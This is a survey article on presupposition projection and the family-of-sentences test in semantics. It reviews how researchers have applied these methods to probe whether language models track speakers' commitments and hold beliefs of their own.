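# Testing whether language models' beliefs survive negation, questions and modal words

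## What is projection, and how do semanticists test for it?

In linguistics, an implication projects if it survives when the clause that carries it becomes part of a larger sentence. Someone who says "Carla stopped smoking" implies that Carla used to smoke and that she no longer does. The question "Did Carla stop smoking?" keeps the first implication but not the second. Semanticists, the linguists and philosophers who study meaning, use this difference to separate what speakers take for granted from what they assert.

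The procedure may also help test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold anything like beliefs or merely react to the wording of a question. They answer many factual questions correctly, but a correct answer to one wording is compatible with either possibility. Negating a sentence, turning it into a question or adding "perhaps" changes the wording in a controlled way, and linguists know a good deal about which implications should survive the change.

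### Entailment and presupposition

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Julian dances salsa. Different sentences, in one language or in several, can express the same proposition. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "Mary owns a sheep" entails "Mary owns an animal".

A presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted. *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences* (Karttunen 1973) presents two precise definitions. On the semantic definition, sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is either true or false. "All of Jack's children are bald" presupposes that Jack has children, so if Jack is childless the sentence is neither true nor false. On the pragmatic definition, a speaker presupposes B by taking its truth for granted and assuming that the audience does the same. A sentence presupposes B only in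 the derived sense that nobody could sincerely utter it without presupposing B. The pragmatic definition matters more for a test of belief because it concerns the speaker's state of mind.

A trigger is a word or construction that introduces a presupposition. The triggers listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) include "stop", "know", "before", definite descriptions ("the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago") and cleft sentences ("It was Jesus who set me free", which presupposes that somebody set me free).

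At-issue content is the main point of an utterance, the part that a direct "no" would deny. If someone replies "No" to "Carla stopped smoking", the reply denies that Carla quit but not that she used to smoke, which the sentence presupposes. Linguists say the speaker is still committed to both parts, meaning answerable for their truth, and so can be faulted if Carla never smoked. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a philosophical note, treats assertion as both a proposal to add something to the common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation share, and a commitment to its truth.

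### The family of sentences

The standard test for projection looks at an implication under four entailment-cancelling operators, expressions under which ordinary entailments no longer follow. Linguists call it the family-of-sentences test, a name that Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, credit to a 1990 textbook by Gennaro Chierchia and Sally McConnell-Ginet. In 2024 Hofmann, de Marneffe and Tonhauser, in *Projection variation*, ran it on the sentence "Cole discovered that Julian dances salsa". The four variants are:

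- Negation: "Cole didn't discover that Julian dances salsa."
- Polar (yes-or-no) question: "Did Cole discover that Julian dances salsa?"
- Epistemic modal, a word for what may be the case: "Perhaps Cole discovered that Julian dances salsa."
- Conditional antecedent, the "if" part: "If Cole discovered that Julian dances salsa, Logan will be joyful."

The plain sentence implies that Julian dances salsa and that Cole found this out. None of the four variants implies that Cole found out. The speaker denies it with "didn't" and leaves it open with the question, "perhaps" and "if". All four still imply that Julian dances salsa, so by the test this implication projects. Hofmann and colleagues measured projection by asking readers whether the speaker is certain that Julian dances salsa, and took a judgement of certainty as a sign of commitment. The readers' ratings came in degrees and varied with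 both the verb and the operator, so the all-or-nothing pattern above is a simplification.

The words "Julian dances salsa" appear in every variant, so a reader might accept them just from having seen them. Changing the verb controls for this. In an earlier talk, *Projection variability of clausal complements across different operators* (2023), the same three linguists contrast "Does Cole know that Julian dances salsa?" with "Does Cole think that Julian dances salsa?" On the textbook view, only someone who asks the first question is committed to Julian dancing salsa. "Know" and "discover" are factive verbs, which presuppose that the clause after them is true. "Think" is non-factive, and even the plain statement "Cole thinks that Julian dances salsa" commits only Cole to the claim.

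Another kind of control checks whether the reader has taken the operator into account. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023), a set of 12,000 sentence pairs, matches each presupposition with an ordinary entailment of the same sentence. "Did the doctor shed tears again?" should imply that the doctor had shed tears before, but not that the doctor shed tears this time. Someone who accepts both inferences has ignored the question form, so their acceptance of the first is not evidence of projection.

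Linguists use four operators because one can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, so the tasting would look like a presupposition if negation were the only test. But "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't suggest this, and "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't had any. Some triggers also sound odd under a particular operator. It is hard to say what "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too" means, but "Perhaps Fred kissed Betty, too" is clear.

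### Why embedding removes one commitment and leaves another

The test depends on distinguishing the content of a clause from the force with which someone utters it. Peter Geach called this distinction the Frege point, after the logician Gottlob Frege. Geach (1965) wrote in *Assertion* that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be recognisably the same proposition.

Geach's main evidence is a pattern of argument that everybody accepts. If Julian dances salsa, Logan will be joyful; Julian dances salsa; therefore Logan will be joyful. Someone who gives this argument asserts that Julian dances salsa in the second premise but not in the first. The argument is valid only if the words express the same proposition both times; otherwise it would rely on an ambiguity. Gilbert Ryle had resisted this conclusion, arguing that a statement cannot occur unstated, so an "if" clause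 must be something less than a statement, a sort of specification for one. Geach thought the word "statement" caused the puzzle. He added that someone who asserts "p or q" asserts neither p nor q, yet the truth of the whole depends on the truth of each part, so unasserted clauses must be able to be true or false.

Negation works in the same way. In "either Ann is at home, or Bob is out and Carol is not at work", the speaker uses "not" without rejecting anything. Geach concluded that rejecting a proposition is the same as asserting its negation, and he suggested that disbelieving something is likewise the same as believing the contrary. This is useful for testing beliefs because it fixes how a sentence and its negation should be related. A person who believes that Julian dances salsa should reject the claim that he doesn't, and the two responses express a single belief.

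So embedding removes the force of at-issue content without changing the content itself. Geach noticed that some expressions also carry an assertion that survives embedding. In his view, "Jim is aware of the fact that his wife is unfaithful" makes two assertions, that Jim is convinced his wife is unfaithful and that she is. The second assertion remains in the question "Is Jim aware of the fact that his wife is unfaithful?", so a person who doubts the infidelity can properly answer neither "yes" nor "no". It also remains when "if" is put in front of the sentence. Geach called such sentences double-barrelled. A linguist would now say that the infidelity is a presupposition and that it projects.

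When a speaker turns an assertion into a question or adds "perhaps" to it, their stance on its main point changes, but what they take for granted stays the same. A listener can therefore compare the family of sentences to find out what the speaker is committed to in all of them.

Geach did not count "know" among his double-barrelled expressions. Someone who said in 1916 "If Russell knows that Wittgenstein is dead, then Wittgenstein is dead" would not have been asserting that Wittgenstein was dead. The example is a good one, but most linguists still count "know" as a presupposition trigger and accept, from examples like this, that presuppositions sometimes fail to project.

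### Cancellation and accommodation

When a presupposition fails to project, linguists often say that the speaker or the context has cancelled it. The simplest case is denial, as in "Cole didn't discover that Julian dances salsa, because Julian doesn't dance at all." A listener who had begun to infer that Julian dances drops the inference, and the sentence is odd but consistent. Without the first negation, the same denial produces a contradiction: "Cole discovered that Julian dances salsa, but Julian doesn't dance at all." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can typically cancel a presupposition under an operator such as negation, but not elsewhere without retracting the whole statement. Speakers can cancel a mere suggestion even without an operator. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that some tarts are left, yet the speaker can add "in fact, he stole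 them all" without contradiction.

Accommodation covers the opposite case, in which a speaker presupposes something new to the listener. The term comes from David Lewis. His 1979 paper *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* compares a conversation to a game with a running score, which includes the current presuppositions. The participants can create or destroy these as they talk. If a colleague says "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" to someone who knows nothing of Betty's habits, the listener will usually add to the common ground, without comment, that Betty used to drink, and then consider whether she is trying to stop. This is global accommodation. In local accommodation, the listener instead applies "maybe" to the past drinking as well, so the sentence means that perhaps Betty used to drink and is now trying to give it up. This reading commits the speaker to much less. Linguists broadly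 agree that people prefer the global reading, but they have not settled why.

Accommodation is common in ordinary talk. Hofmann and colleagues cite a corpus study by Jennifer Spenader in which listeners would have had to accommodate the presupposition in 81 of 109 uses of factive verbs. Speakers regularly present new information as if everybody already knew it, and it is accepted as long as nobody objects. Accommodation is harder with some triggers, such as "too". If someone says "Wilma is pregnant, too" out of the blue, the listener is left wondering who else is.

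### Explanations of projection

To explain why some implications project and others don't, Karttunen first sorted the expressions that can embed a clause into three kinds. Holes, such as "know", "stop" and "possible", let every presupposition through. Plugs, mostly verbs of saying, let none through. For example, "Cecilia asked Fred to kiss her again" does not commit the speaker to an earlier kiss, even if Cecilia's request presupposed one. Filters, the connectives "if", "and" and "or", can block some. In "If A, then B", the presuppositions of A always project, and those of B project unless A entails them. So "If Jack has children, then all of Jack's children are bald" leaves open whether Jack has any. The test puts the trigger in the "if" part of a conditional because presuppositions there always project.

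Irene Heim's theory of 1983 tried to derive these facts from the way sentences change a context. Take the context c to be the set of possible worlds compatible with what the conversation has established. Adding a sentence S to c keeps only the worlds in which S is true, and the operation is defined only if the presuppositions of S hold in every world of c. Negation then has a simple rule:

c + not-S = c − (c + S)

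Computing the right-hand side requires adding S to c first, so "not-S" has the same presuppositions as S. For "A and B", the rule is (c + A) + B. In "Malia has a dog and her dog is loyal", the local context for the second clause already includes the information that Malia has a dog, so the whole sentence does not presuppose it. Simons describes a well-known problem with this approach in *On Heim's approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions*. The rule (c + B) + A would give "and" the same truth conditions but different presuppositions, so truth conditions alone do not determine what projects, although Heim had hoped they would.

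*What projects and why* (Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues, 2010) proposes a third account, in which operators apply only to at-issue content and the rest projects. A proposition is at issue if settling whether it is true would help to answer the question under discussion, which is the question, spoken or not, that the speakers are trying to settle. Suppose someone asks a nutritionist who has visited some schools what was most surprising about the first graders, and the nutritionist answers, "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables." The negation applies to the children's knowledge, because whether they knew helps to answer the question. Whether you can eat raw vegetables does not help to answer it, so that content projects.

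This account covers implications that are not presuppositions in the traditional sense. "Malena, who is Juan's friend, did not go to Caaguasu" still implies the friendship, although the speaker may well be offering it as news. The account also explains the effect of stress. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher warns a student that if the teaching assistant discovers that the student's work is plagiarized, the Dean will hear of it. With stress on "discovers", the warning sounds like an accusation, but with stress on "plagiarized", the teacher may have no view about the work. None of these accounts predicts the differences between verbs and operators that Hofmann and colleagues measured.

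### From speakers to language models

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is as the next one. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, researchers can compare the probability of "Yes", called an answer probability, with that of "No". To produce these probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in layer after layer. Researchers can record the activations and use a truth probe to look for a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones. A model's belief might therefore be detectable in its answer probabilities or in its activations.

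Neither measurement by itself turns the linguists' test into a test of belief. The family of sentences shows what a speaker is committed to, and a model that reads "Did Cole discover that Julian dances salsa?" is not the speaker. It may correctly judge that the person asking takes it for granted that Julian dances salsa. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025) prompted models for judgements of this sort in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*. But a model could pass every such test without having any view of its own on whether Julian dances salsa.

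## Do models infer what a speaker takes for granted as people do?

The comparison needs a human baseline, and people's judgements don't fit the textbook pattern neatly. In the 2024 experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, participants imagined walking into the kitchen at a party and overhearing a remark, such as Christopher saying "Perhaps Cole discovered that Julian dances salsa." They then answered the question "Is Christopher certain that Julian dances salsa?" on a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). Many studies of projection use this "certain that" question.

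### People's ratings under the four operators

Hofmann and colleagues combined 20 verbs with 20 embedded clauses and tested every combination under all four operators. Linguists usually class five of the verbs ("be annoyed", "know", "reveal", "discover" and "see") as factive. The other 15 included "think", "say", "hear", "inform" and "prove". The twelve experiments each used one operator and together produced usable data from 2,682 people.

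The average rating over the 20 verbs was 0.48 under both "perhaps" and negation, 0.52 in questions and 0.56 in conditionals. The differences are statistically reliable but small, so on average the four operators behave alike. These averages pool verbs with high ratings, such as "know", and verbs with low ones, such as "pretend", so a value near 0.5 doesn't mean that participants were undecided about most sentences.

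The operators differ more within a single verb, and their order changes from verb to verb. The clause after "be annoyed" projected most in questions, then under negation, then in conditionals, and least under "perhaps". The clause after "reveal" projected most in conditionals and least under negation and "perhaps", which tied. These results contradict Karttunen's well-known 1971 claim that true factives such as "regret" project under every operator, whereas "semi-factives" such as "discover" do so reliably only under negation. None of the five factive verbs projected uniformly across operators, and "discover" and "reveal" did not project most under negation.

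The ratings also showed no gap between factive and non-factive verbs. "Inform" and "acknowledge", which are classed as non-factive, scored as high as some of the factives or higher. "Announce" averaged 0.55 and "demonstrate" 0.43, though a strict division would put both at the bottom of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between verb and operator in MegaVeridicality, an older set of ratings for 517 verbs. Its participants read sentences with deliberately little content, such as "Somebody didn't know that a particular thing happened", and answered "Did that thing happen?"

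A middling rating could mean that commitment comes in degrees and the participant thinks the speaker is fairly committed, or that a speaker is either committed or not and the participant is unsure which. Hofmann and colleagues leave this open, and a middling rating from a model is ambiguous in the same way.

The order of the operators does not seem to carry over to other languages or sets of verbs. Two years earlier, in *Projective variability of (semi)factive verbs in family of sentence contexts*, Sieker and Solstad had put the "certain that" question to 105 participants in German, using three factive verbs and three semi-factives. The two groups averaged 0.85 and 0.86, so Karttunen's distinction made no difference here either. Projection did vary with the operator, and it was strongest under negation, where the English ratings had been among the lowest. The verb "enthüllen" ("reveal") projected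 least under every operator, although it belonged to the factive group. Sieker and Solstad suggest that revealing something implies it was not public before, which makes the speaker's certainty less obvious.

People's ratings are graded, so a model that rated every factive verb at 1 and every other verb at 0 would match the textbook distinction but not people's ratings.

### The effect of what readers already believe

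Some of the variation comes from readers' own beliefs. Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser showed in 2021 that people rate a speaker as more certain of a claim when they find the claim likely themselves. Participants thought it fairly likely that Julian dances salsa when told that he is Cuban, and less likely when told that he is German. When Scott asked "Does Cole know that Julian dances salsa?", participants who had been told Julian is Cuban also rated Scott as more certain that Julian dances salsa.

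That analysis pooled all the verbs, so a few of them might have produced the whole effect. *Projection inferences*, a later paper in the journal *Glossa Psycholinguistics*, looked at each of the 20 verbs separately. In its first experiment, 505 people rated how likely each claim was and then how certain the speaker was. The effect appeared for every verb, factive or not. Asking the same people both questions might have created the effect, so the 508 participants in a second experiment rated only the speaker's certainty, and the likelihood ratings came from other people. The effect again appeared for every verb.

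The effect of background knowledge was weaker, and for some verbs absent, among participants who had just answered separate questions about what the speaker was asking. The paper's explanation is that these questions drew attention to the speaker's purpose and away from background knowledge. For 14 of the 20 verbs, in both experiments, the embedded clause also projected more when participants thought the speaker was asking about something other than that clause. The at-issueness account of Simons and colleagues predicts this direction, but "suggest" showed the opposite and the remaining verbs gave no consistent result.

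It is reasonable for readers' prior beliefs to influence how they judge a speaker's commitments. Someone who knows that Julian is Cuban can expect the speaker to know it too and to draw the same conclusion. But this makes the judgement partly one about the world, so it is harder to use such judgements to study what the reader believes.

### Early tests of models

The first tests of models used natural language inference rather than ratings. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". IMPPRES, from 2020, consists of sentences made by filling templates with different words, with triggers placed under several operators. BERT, an early language model from Google, got some of the projection patterns right but not consistently across operators. NOPE, from 2021, contains sentences that people had written or spoken, with ten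 types of trigger, and human judgements of each. Asami and Sugawara built PROPRES because earlier studies had either lacked a human baseline or tested negation alone.

*There is No Spoon*, by Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, describes a 2022 study in which Jad Kabbara and Jackie Cheung made small changes to IMPPRES sentences and found that models with strong scores elsewhere often failed on the altered versions. Human ratings also show small differences between verbs, such as "know" projecting a little more than "inform", which these datasets cannot record with only three labels.

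### GPT models against a model of speaker and listener

In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (2025), Pan and Bergen gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the rating task itself, using materials from Degen and Tonhauser's 2021 experiments. In the prior task, a model read a fact such as "Julian is German" and rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that Julian dances salsa. In the projection task, it read the same fact and then a speaker's question ("Paul asks: Does John know that Julian dances salsa?"), and rated whether Paul was certain that Julian dances salsa. The study used the same 20 verbs as the human study and 20 embedded clauses, each with one fact that made it more likely and one that made it less likely.

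Pan and Bergen wanted to know whether a system can match people at this task without any explicit representation of beliefs. For comparison they used a Bayesian model, one that handles degrees of belief by the rules of probability. It belongs to a family called Rational Speech Act models, in which a listener works out what a speaker believes by considering how speakers choose their words. Let u be the speaker's utterance and b the speaker's degree of belief in the embedded clause. A literal listener takes each utterance to mean that b lies above a threshold θ, which depends on the verb:

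L0(b | u) ∝ 1 if b > θ(u), and 0 otherwise

The speaker has five possible questions: a plain "p?", and "know" or "think" followed by either p or not-p. The speaker tends to choose a question that would inform the literal listener about b at a low cost C. Negation and an embedded clause each add to the cost, and the number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the better options:

S1(u | b) ∝ exp(α × [ln L0(b | u) − C(u)])

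The last step gives the rating. A pragmatic listener combines reasoning about the speaker with a prior expectation P(b):

L1(b | u) ∝ S1(u | b) × P(main clause at issue | u) + P(b) × P(embedded clause at issue | u)

If Paul's question is mainly about what John knows, the listener uses Paul's choice of words to judge whether Paul thinks Julian dances salsa. If it is mainly about whether Julian dances salsa, his wording is little evidence of his view, so the listener relies on what seemed likely beforehand.

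All three GPT models passed the prior task. The more favourable fact raised their likelihood ratings by 0.53 to 0.56, though their ratings varied less from item to item than people's did. In the projection task, the more favourable fact raised the speaker's rated certainty by 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.20 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4 the increase was only 0.08 (p = 0.04), which Pan and Bergen call significant in one place and not significant in another. GPT-4 did better at distinguishing between verbs, and its ratings followed a gradient like the human one. The other two models showed that gradient only when the fact made the claim likely. When it made the claim unlikely, they gave low ratings to nearly every verb except clear factives such as "know" and "be annoyed".

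Pan and Bergen compared how well each system predicts the human ratings for "know" and "think", the only two verbs the Bayesian model covers. They used the Akaike information criterion, on which a lower score is better. The Bayesian model scored 222, GPT-4 309, GPT-4o 342 and GPT-3.5-turbo 380. Adding the Bayesian predictions to those of any GPT model improved the fit considerably (p < 0.001 each time), but adding a GPT model's predictions to the Bayesian ones did not help (p = 0.64, 0.23 and 0.90). Pan and Bergen conclude that inferring other people's beliefs might require explicit representations of belief.

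The fit statistics don't support much of that conclusion. Pan's earlier work fitted the Bayesian model's three free parameters to human ratings for the same two verbs, whereas the GPT models had no such tuning. The statistical comparison also doesn't penalize a system whose ratings are too high or too low by a constant amount. This matters because the Bayesian model's ratings were 0.14 too high for "know" and 0.22 too high for "think". GPT-4 matched the human average for "know" almost exactly and was 0.25 too low for "think". A fairer summary is that GPT-4 handled "know" well, that all three GPT models gave speakers who used "think" lower certainty ratings than people did, and that the small Bayesian model, fitted to human data, tracked the effect of prior belief better.

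One explanation for the low "think" ratings is that the verb hints at falsehood, since a speaker who could have said "know" but said "think" may have had a reason. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and found that both the models and human participants leaned towards ascribing a false belief to a character when the text used "thinks". The GPT models may therefore have made the same inference as people, but too strongly.

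The ratings also depended on the wording of the final question. When Pan and Bergen asked whether the speaker "believes" the claim instead of whether the speaker is "certain" of it, GPT-4 no longer reproduced the differences between verbs, but prior likelihood affected its ratings in a more human-like way.

### Agreement with human annotators

Pan and Bergen's sentences all follow one pattern. Atwell and colleagues tested six open models (three of Meta's Llama models, Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral, and Microsoft's Phi 4) on more varied material from NOPE, MegaVeridicality and the CommitmentBank. The CommitmentBank contains 1,200 passages from news, fiction and conversation. For each passage, annotators had rated the speaker's certainty about an embedded clause from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true).

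The larger models ordered the CommitmentBank passages much as people did. With a few worked examples in the prompt and the surrounding text included, Llama 3.3 reached a rank correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. On MegaVeridicality, worked examples raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.55 to 0.82 and Mixtral's from 0.07 to 0.57, though Phi 4 stayed near 0.1. Atwell and colleagues suggest that sentences about "a particular thing" happening contain so little information that models tend to give noncommittal answers without examples. The models did poorly on NOPE, where the best, Mixtral, scored 0.52 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over the three labels.

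All six models agreed with people less on factive verbs than on non-factive ones. The gap was largest for Mixtral, at 0.44 against 0.65. Factive verbs are the textbook presupposition triggers, so a projection test built around them would use the sentences on which these models are least like people. On NOPE, the models tended to do best on clause-embedding verbs and often did badly on clefts and temporal adverbs, the reverse of the order the NOPE paper reported for earlier models.

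The gender of the verb's subject, which should be irrelevant, also seemed to affect the models' judgements. On the CommitmentBank, every model agreed with people less when the subject was female (0.45 against 0.72 for Mixtral). To rule out bias in the annotators, Atwell and colleagues took MegaVeridicality sentences about "someone" and changed the subject to "a man" or "a woman" before giving them to GPT-3. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.14 for "a man" and 0.10 for "a woman". But the human ratings were still those for "someone", and most of the fall occurred whichever phrase replaced it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a trivial change of wording can alter a model's judgements than that female subjects reduce its agreement with people.

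### Pragmatic understanding or shallow cues?

A model's agreement with people would show pragmatic understanding, the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond what they literally say, only if simpler shortcuts could not produce the same answers. For example, a model might accept a hypothesis because its words appear in the premise, or react to a trigger word regardless of what the word applies to. Three studies from 2026 tested for such shortcuts.

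Wörgötter and colleagues studied presuppositions of existence. "All unicorns hit the ball" normally presupposes that there are unicorns, and this presupposition should survive, perhaps more weakly, in "Did all unicorns hit the ball?" They wrote 16,000 pairs of sentences with ten determiners, including "every", "the", "some" and "no", and asked whether the first sentence implies that there was at least one unicorn or that there was none. The sentences were plain statements, questions, conditionals or statements with "might". The researchers left out negation because "All unicorns did not hit the ball" has two readings.

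They also ran a control with 1,600 other pairs to check whether a model's labels took the operator into account. "Did the unicorns hit the ball?" leaves open whether the unicorns hit it, so the correct label for "The unicorns hit the ball" is "neutral". The table gives results for DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that other researchers had trained on the inference task, and for two chat models that received only instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

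| Model | Measure (%) | Plain | Conditional | "Might" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Accepts existence | 86.6 | 87.1 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| | Control correct | 100 | 69.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accepts existence | 88.6 | 81.4 | 85.5 | 58.8 |
| | Control correct | 100 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Accepts existence | 91.7 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 94.6 |
| | Control correct | 100 | 32.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

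Gemma got none of the control questions right, so there is no evidence that it processed the sentences as questions. Without the control, it would have looked like the best model at inferring what a speaker takes for granted, since it accepted that unicorns exist after 94.6% of questions. Wörgötter and colleagues attribute the control failures to a tendency to label any negated hypothesis a contradiction. Adding six worked examples to the prompt helped only a little, and the results then depended heavily on which examples they chose.

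The results changed when Wörgötter and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on general inference data that contained no presuppositions of this type. Both models then got at least 95% of the control items right in conditionals and with "might", and between 62% and 67% in questions. They still accepted existence in most cases, but less often under "might" and in questions, and almost never after "no". The researchers conclude that the models had been sensitive to existence presuppositions all along and that training made the sensitivity systematic. This is plausible, and it means that a bad score from instructions alone may show only that a model is bad at the labelling task. But they collected no human ratings, so their results don't show whether people's acceptance falls by the same amount in questions.

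A second experiment put a sentence such as "There is a world where unicorns were fictional" before the premise. In the trained Llama, the probability of accepting existence dropped to between 0.10 and 0.23. This resembles how people use context to cancel a presupposition, though a model could get the same result by ignoring the premise and comparing the new sentence directly with "There was at least one unicorn." The drop was smaller in conditionals and questions than in plain statements, which is better evidence that the premise matters.

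The clearest evidence that models rely on shallow cues comes from conditionals. In "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the trigger "his wife" is in the main clause. Theories in the tradition of Heim predict a weak presupposition, that if Theo hates sonnets then he has a wife, but people normally conclude outright that he has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not agreed on a solution.

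Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, tested four small models on 900 such sentences. Two of them, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, matched the human label every time and never matched the theoretical prediction. However, all 900 sentences had the human label "entailment", so a model that always answered "entailment" would also have matched every label.

"If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Star Wars* again" implies that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*. Azin and colleagues replaced the film with *Titanic* but kept the hypothesis about *Star Wars*, so the correct answer became "neutral". Before any extra training, the models gave that answer for only 24% to 52% of sentences with such substitutions. After training on a related set of conditionals, all four got fewer than 4% of the "again" sentences right. They had apparently learned to answer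 "entailment" whenever "again" appeared in a certain position, regardless of what came before it.

Training also created a new error. When Azin and colleagues changed only irrelevant words in the "again" sentences, three of the four models scored below 15%, although most had scored over 80% on the same sentences before training. The models had learned a misleading association in the training data between related context and the label "neutral". So training on inference can make projection more stable, as in the unicorn experiments, or replace it with reliance on a misleading cue, depending on the examples. These failures are limited evidence, because the models had roughly a billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards, and a single linguist checked the labels of the altered sentences.

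The second study of conditionals, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), included a much stronger model and a proper human sample. It collected ratings from 120 people, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers wrote 90 sentences in which the "if" part was relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to the presupposition. For example, being a scuba diver is relevant to owning a wetsuit, but liking coffee is not. A separate group of 30 people had confirmed that these differences affected how likely the presupposed content seemed. Assuming that the speaker was honest, participants and models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. Half of the conditions added a line of background, such as where the person in the sentence came from.

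People gave the highest ratings, about 5.3, when the presupposition was likely in itself and the "if" part was relevant. An irrelevant "if" part lowered their ratings substantially, especially for things that few people own. The two small models came closest to people. Qwen's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.25 without the background line and 0.38 with it, and Llama had the smallest average error, 1.14 points. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with human ratings in either condition.

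GPT-5's ratings went the other way, averaging 5.83 without the background line when the "if" part was relevant and 6.53 when it was irrelevant. It gave a 6 both to the example about a scuba diver who will bring his wetsuit and to the one about Sara, who will bring her wetsuit if she likes coffee. Azin and colleagues take the identical ratings as a sign that GPT-5 relied on the words "his" and "her" and ignored relevance.

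However, GPT-5's disagreement with people may be poor evidence that it failed to understand what the speaker took for granted. Azin and colleagues based their sentences on an account in which listeners read a presupposition as conditional when the "if" part makes it much more likely, and as simply true when it doesn't. On that account, Sara's wetsuit should get the higher rating, because an honest speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" implies that Sara owns one. The human participants may have given more weight to how few coffee drinkers own wetsuits.

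Azin and colleagues also had the models explain their ratings. Another model, Claude Haiku, scored the explanations against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, which included whether the explanation identified the trigger. With the background line included, GPT-5 satisfied 63% of the checklist and Gemini 61%, compared with 41% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. So the models whose ratings most resembled people's scored lowest on their explanations. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models match people through word associations, without pragmatic competence. They add that the larger models may just be better at writing explanations, since a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with Claude's verdicts 79% of the time and with each other 89% of the time, so the checklist scores are only roughly reliable.

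Small models can agree with people while ignoring the operator or the content of the trigger, so agreement doesn't prove pragmatic understanding. But not all models necessarily work this way. The worst failures come from small or untrained systems, and GPT-4's ratings for "know" and the larger Llama models' results on natural passages are hard to explain by one crude heuristic. Nobody has yet run the swapped-trigger test on a model as strong as GPT-5. Doing so would do more to settle the question than another comparison of average ratings.

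### The speaker's commitments and the model's own

Even a perfect score would not show what the model itself believes, since the correct answers depend on what the speaker thinks. Most of the people in these sentences are also invented, so a model has no information about Julian's dancing or Nadia's taste in films beyond what is in the prompt.

Some tasks do ask about the world rather than the speaker. MegaVeridicality asks whether "that thing" happened, and the 2026 study of conditionals asks how likely the presupposition is to be true. But the sentence is the only evidence given, and the instructions in the study of conditionals add that the speaker is honest, so the answers still report what the speaker's words imply.

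The effect of prior belief is the only result in which a reader's own view of the world clearly affects the ratings. GPT-4o rated Paul as more certain when told that Julian was Cuban, because it drew on what it had learned in training about Cubans and salsa. But the rating is at best indirect evidence of the model's own expectation, because the model may have used the fact to estimate what Paul would think, as a careful human listener would.

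## How could a test of sentences become a test of a model's own beliefs?

Linguists use the family of sentences to find out what a speaker takes for granted. A researcher can use the same sentences to test a model's beliefs, but has to ask a different question about them and expect different answers.

### Reader, addressee and speaker

A model can have three roles in such a test. As a reader, it judges someone else's remark, for example by estimating whether Christopher is certain that Julian dances salsa. As an addressee, it receives a remark or question that takes something for granted, and the researcher checks whether the model keeps its own view. As a speaker, it writes sentences, and the researcher examines what they presuppose.

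A test bears on a model's own beliefs only when the model is the addressee or speaker of a sentence, not just its reader. Suppose a user asks, "Did Tom find out that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" A good reader would report that the user thinks Sydney is the capital, but a well-informed addressee would still treat Canberra as the capital.

When asked whether a speaker believes a claim, models sometimes judge whether the claim is true instead. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but when X was false the models often answered as if the question were whether X is true. With four common phrases ("I believe", "I think", "I suppose" and "I am certain"), their accuracy on false claims averaged 48%. Adding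 an instruction not to check the facts raised it to 81%. A question about a speaker's belief can therefore draw out the model's own view, so the wording has to make clear whose view it is about.

A good score as a reader is no substitute for testing the model as an addressee. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found that models were better at judging whether a reply had rejected a false presupposition than at rejecting one themselves. (They call the model that replies a "speaker", but it is an addressee in the sense used here, because it responds to somebody else's presupposition.) The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the judging prompt stated the false presupposition, while the replying prompt left the model to notice it.

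A single reply can show how a model behaves as both addressee and speaker. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a German-language experiment in which one question was whether the far-right party AfD resented the fact that its politician Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at a rival party's conference. There was no such course. Llama 3 replied, in translation, "Yes, the AfD took it badly that Tino Chrupalla held a language course" there. The model failed to object as an addressee, and it went further as a speaker by using "took it badly that", a trigger that presupposes the course.

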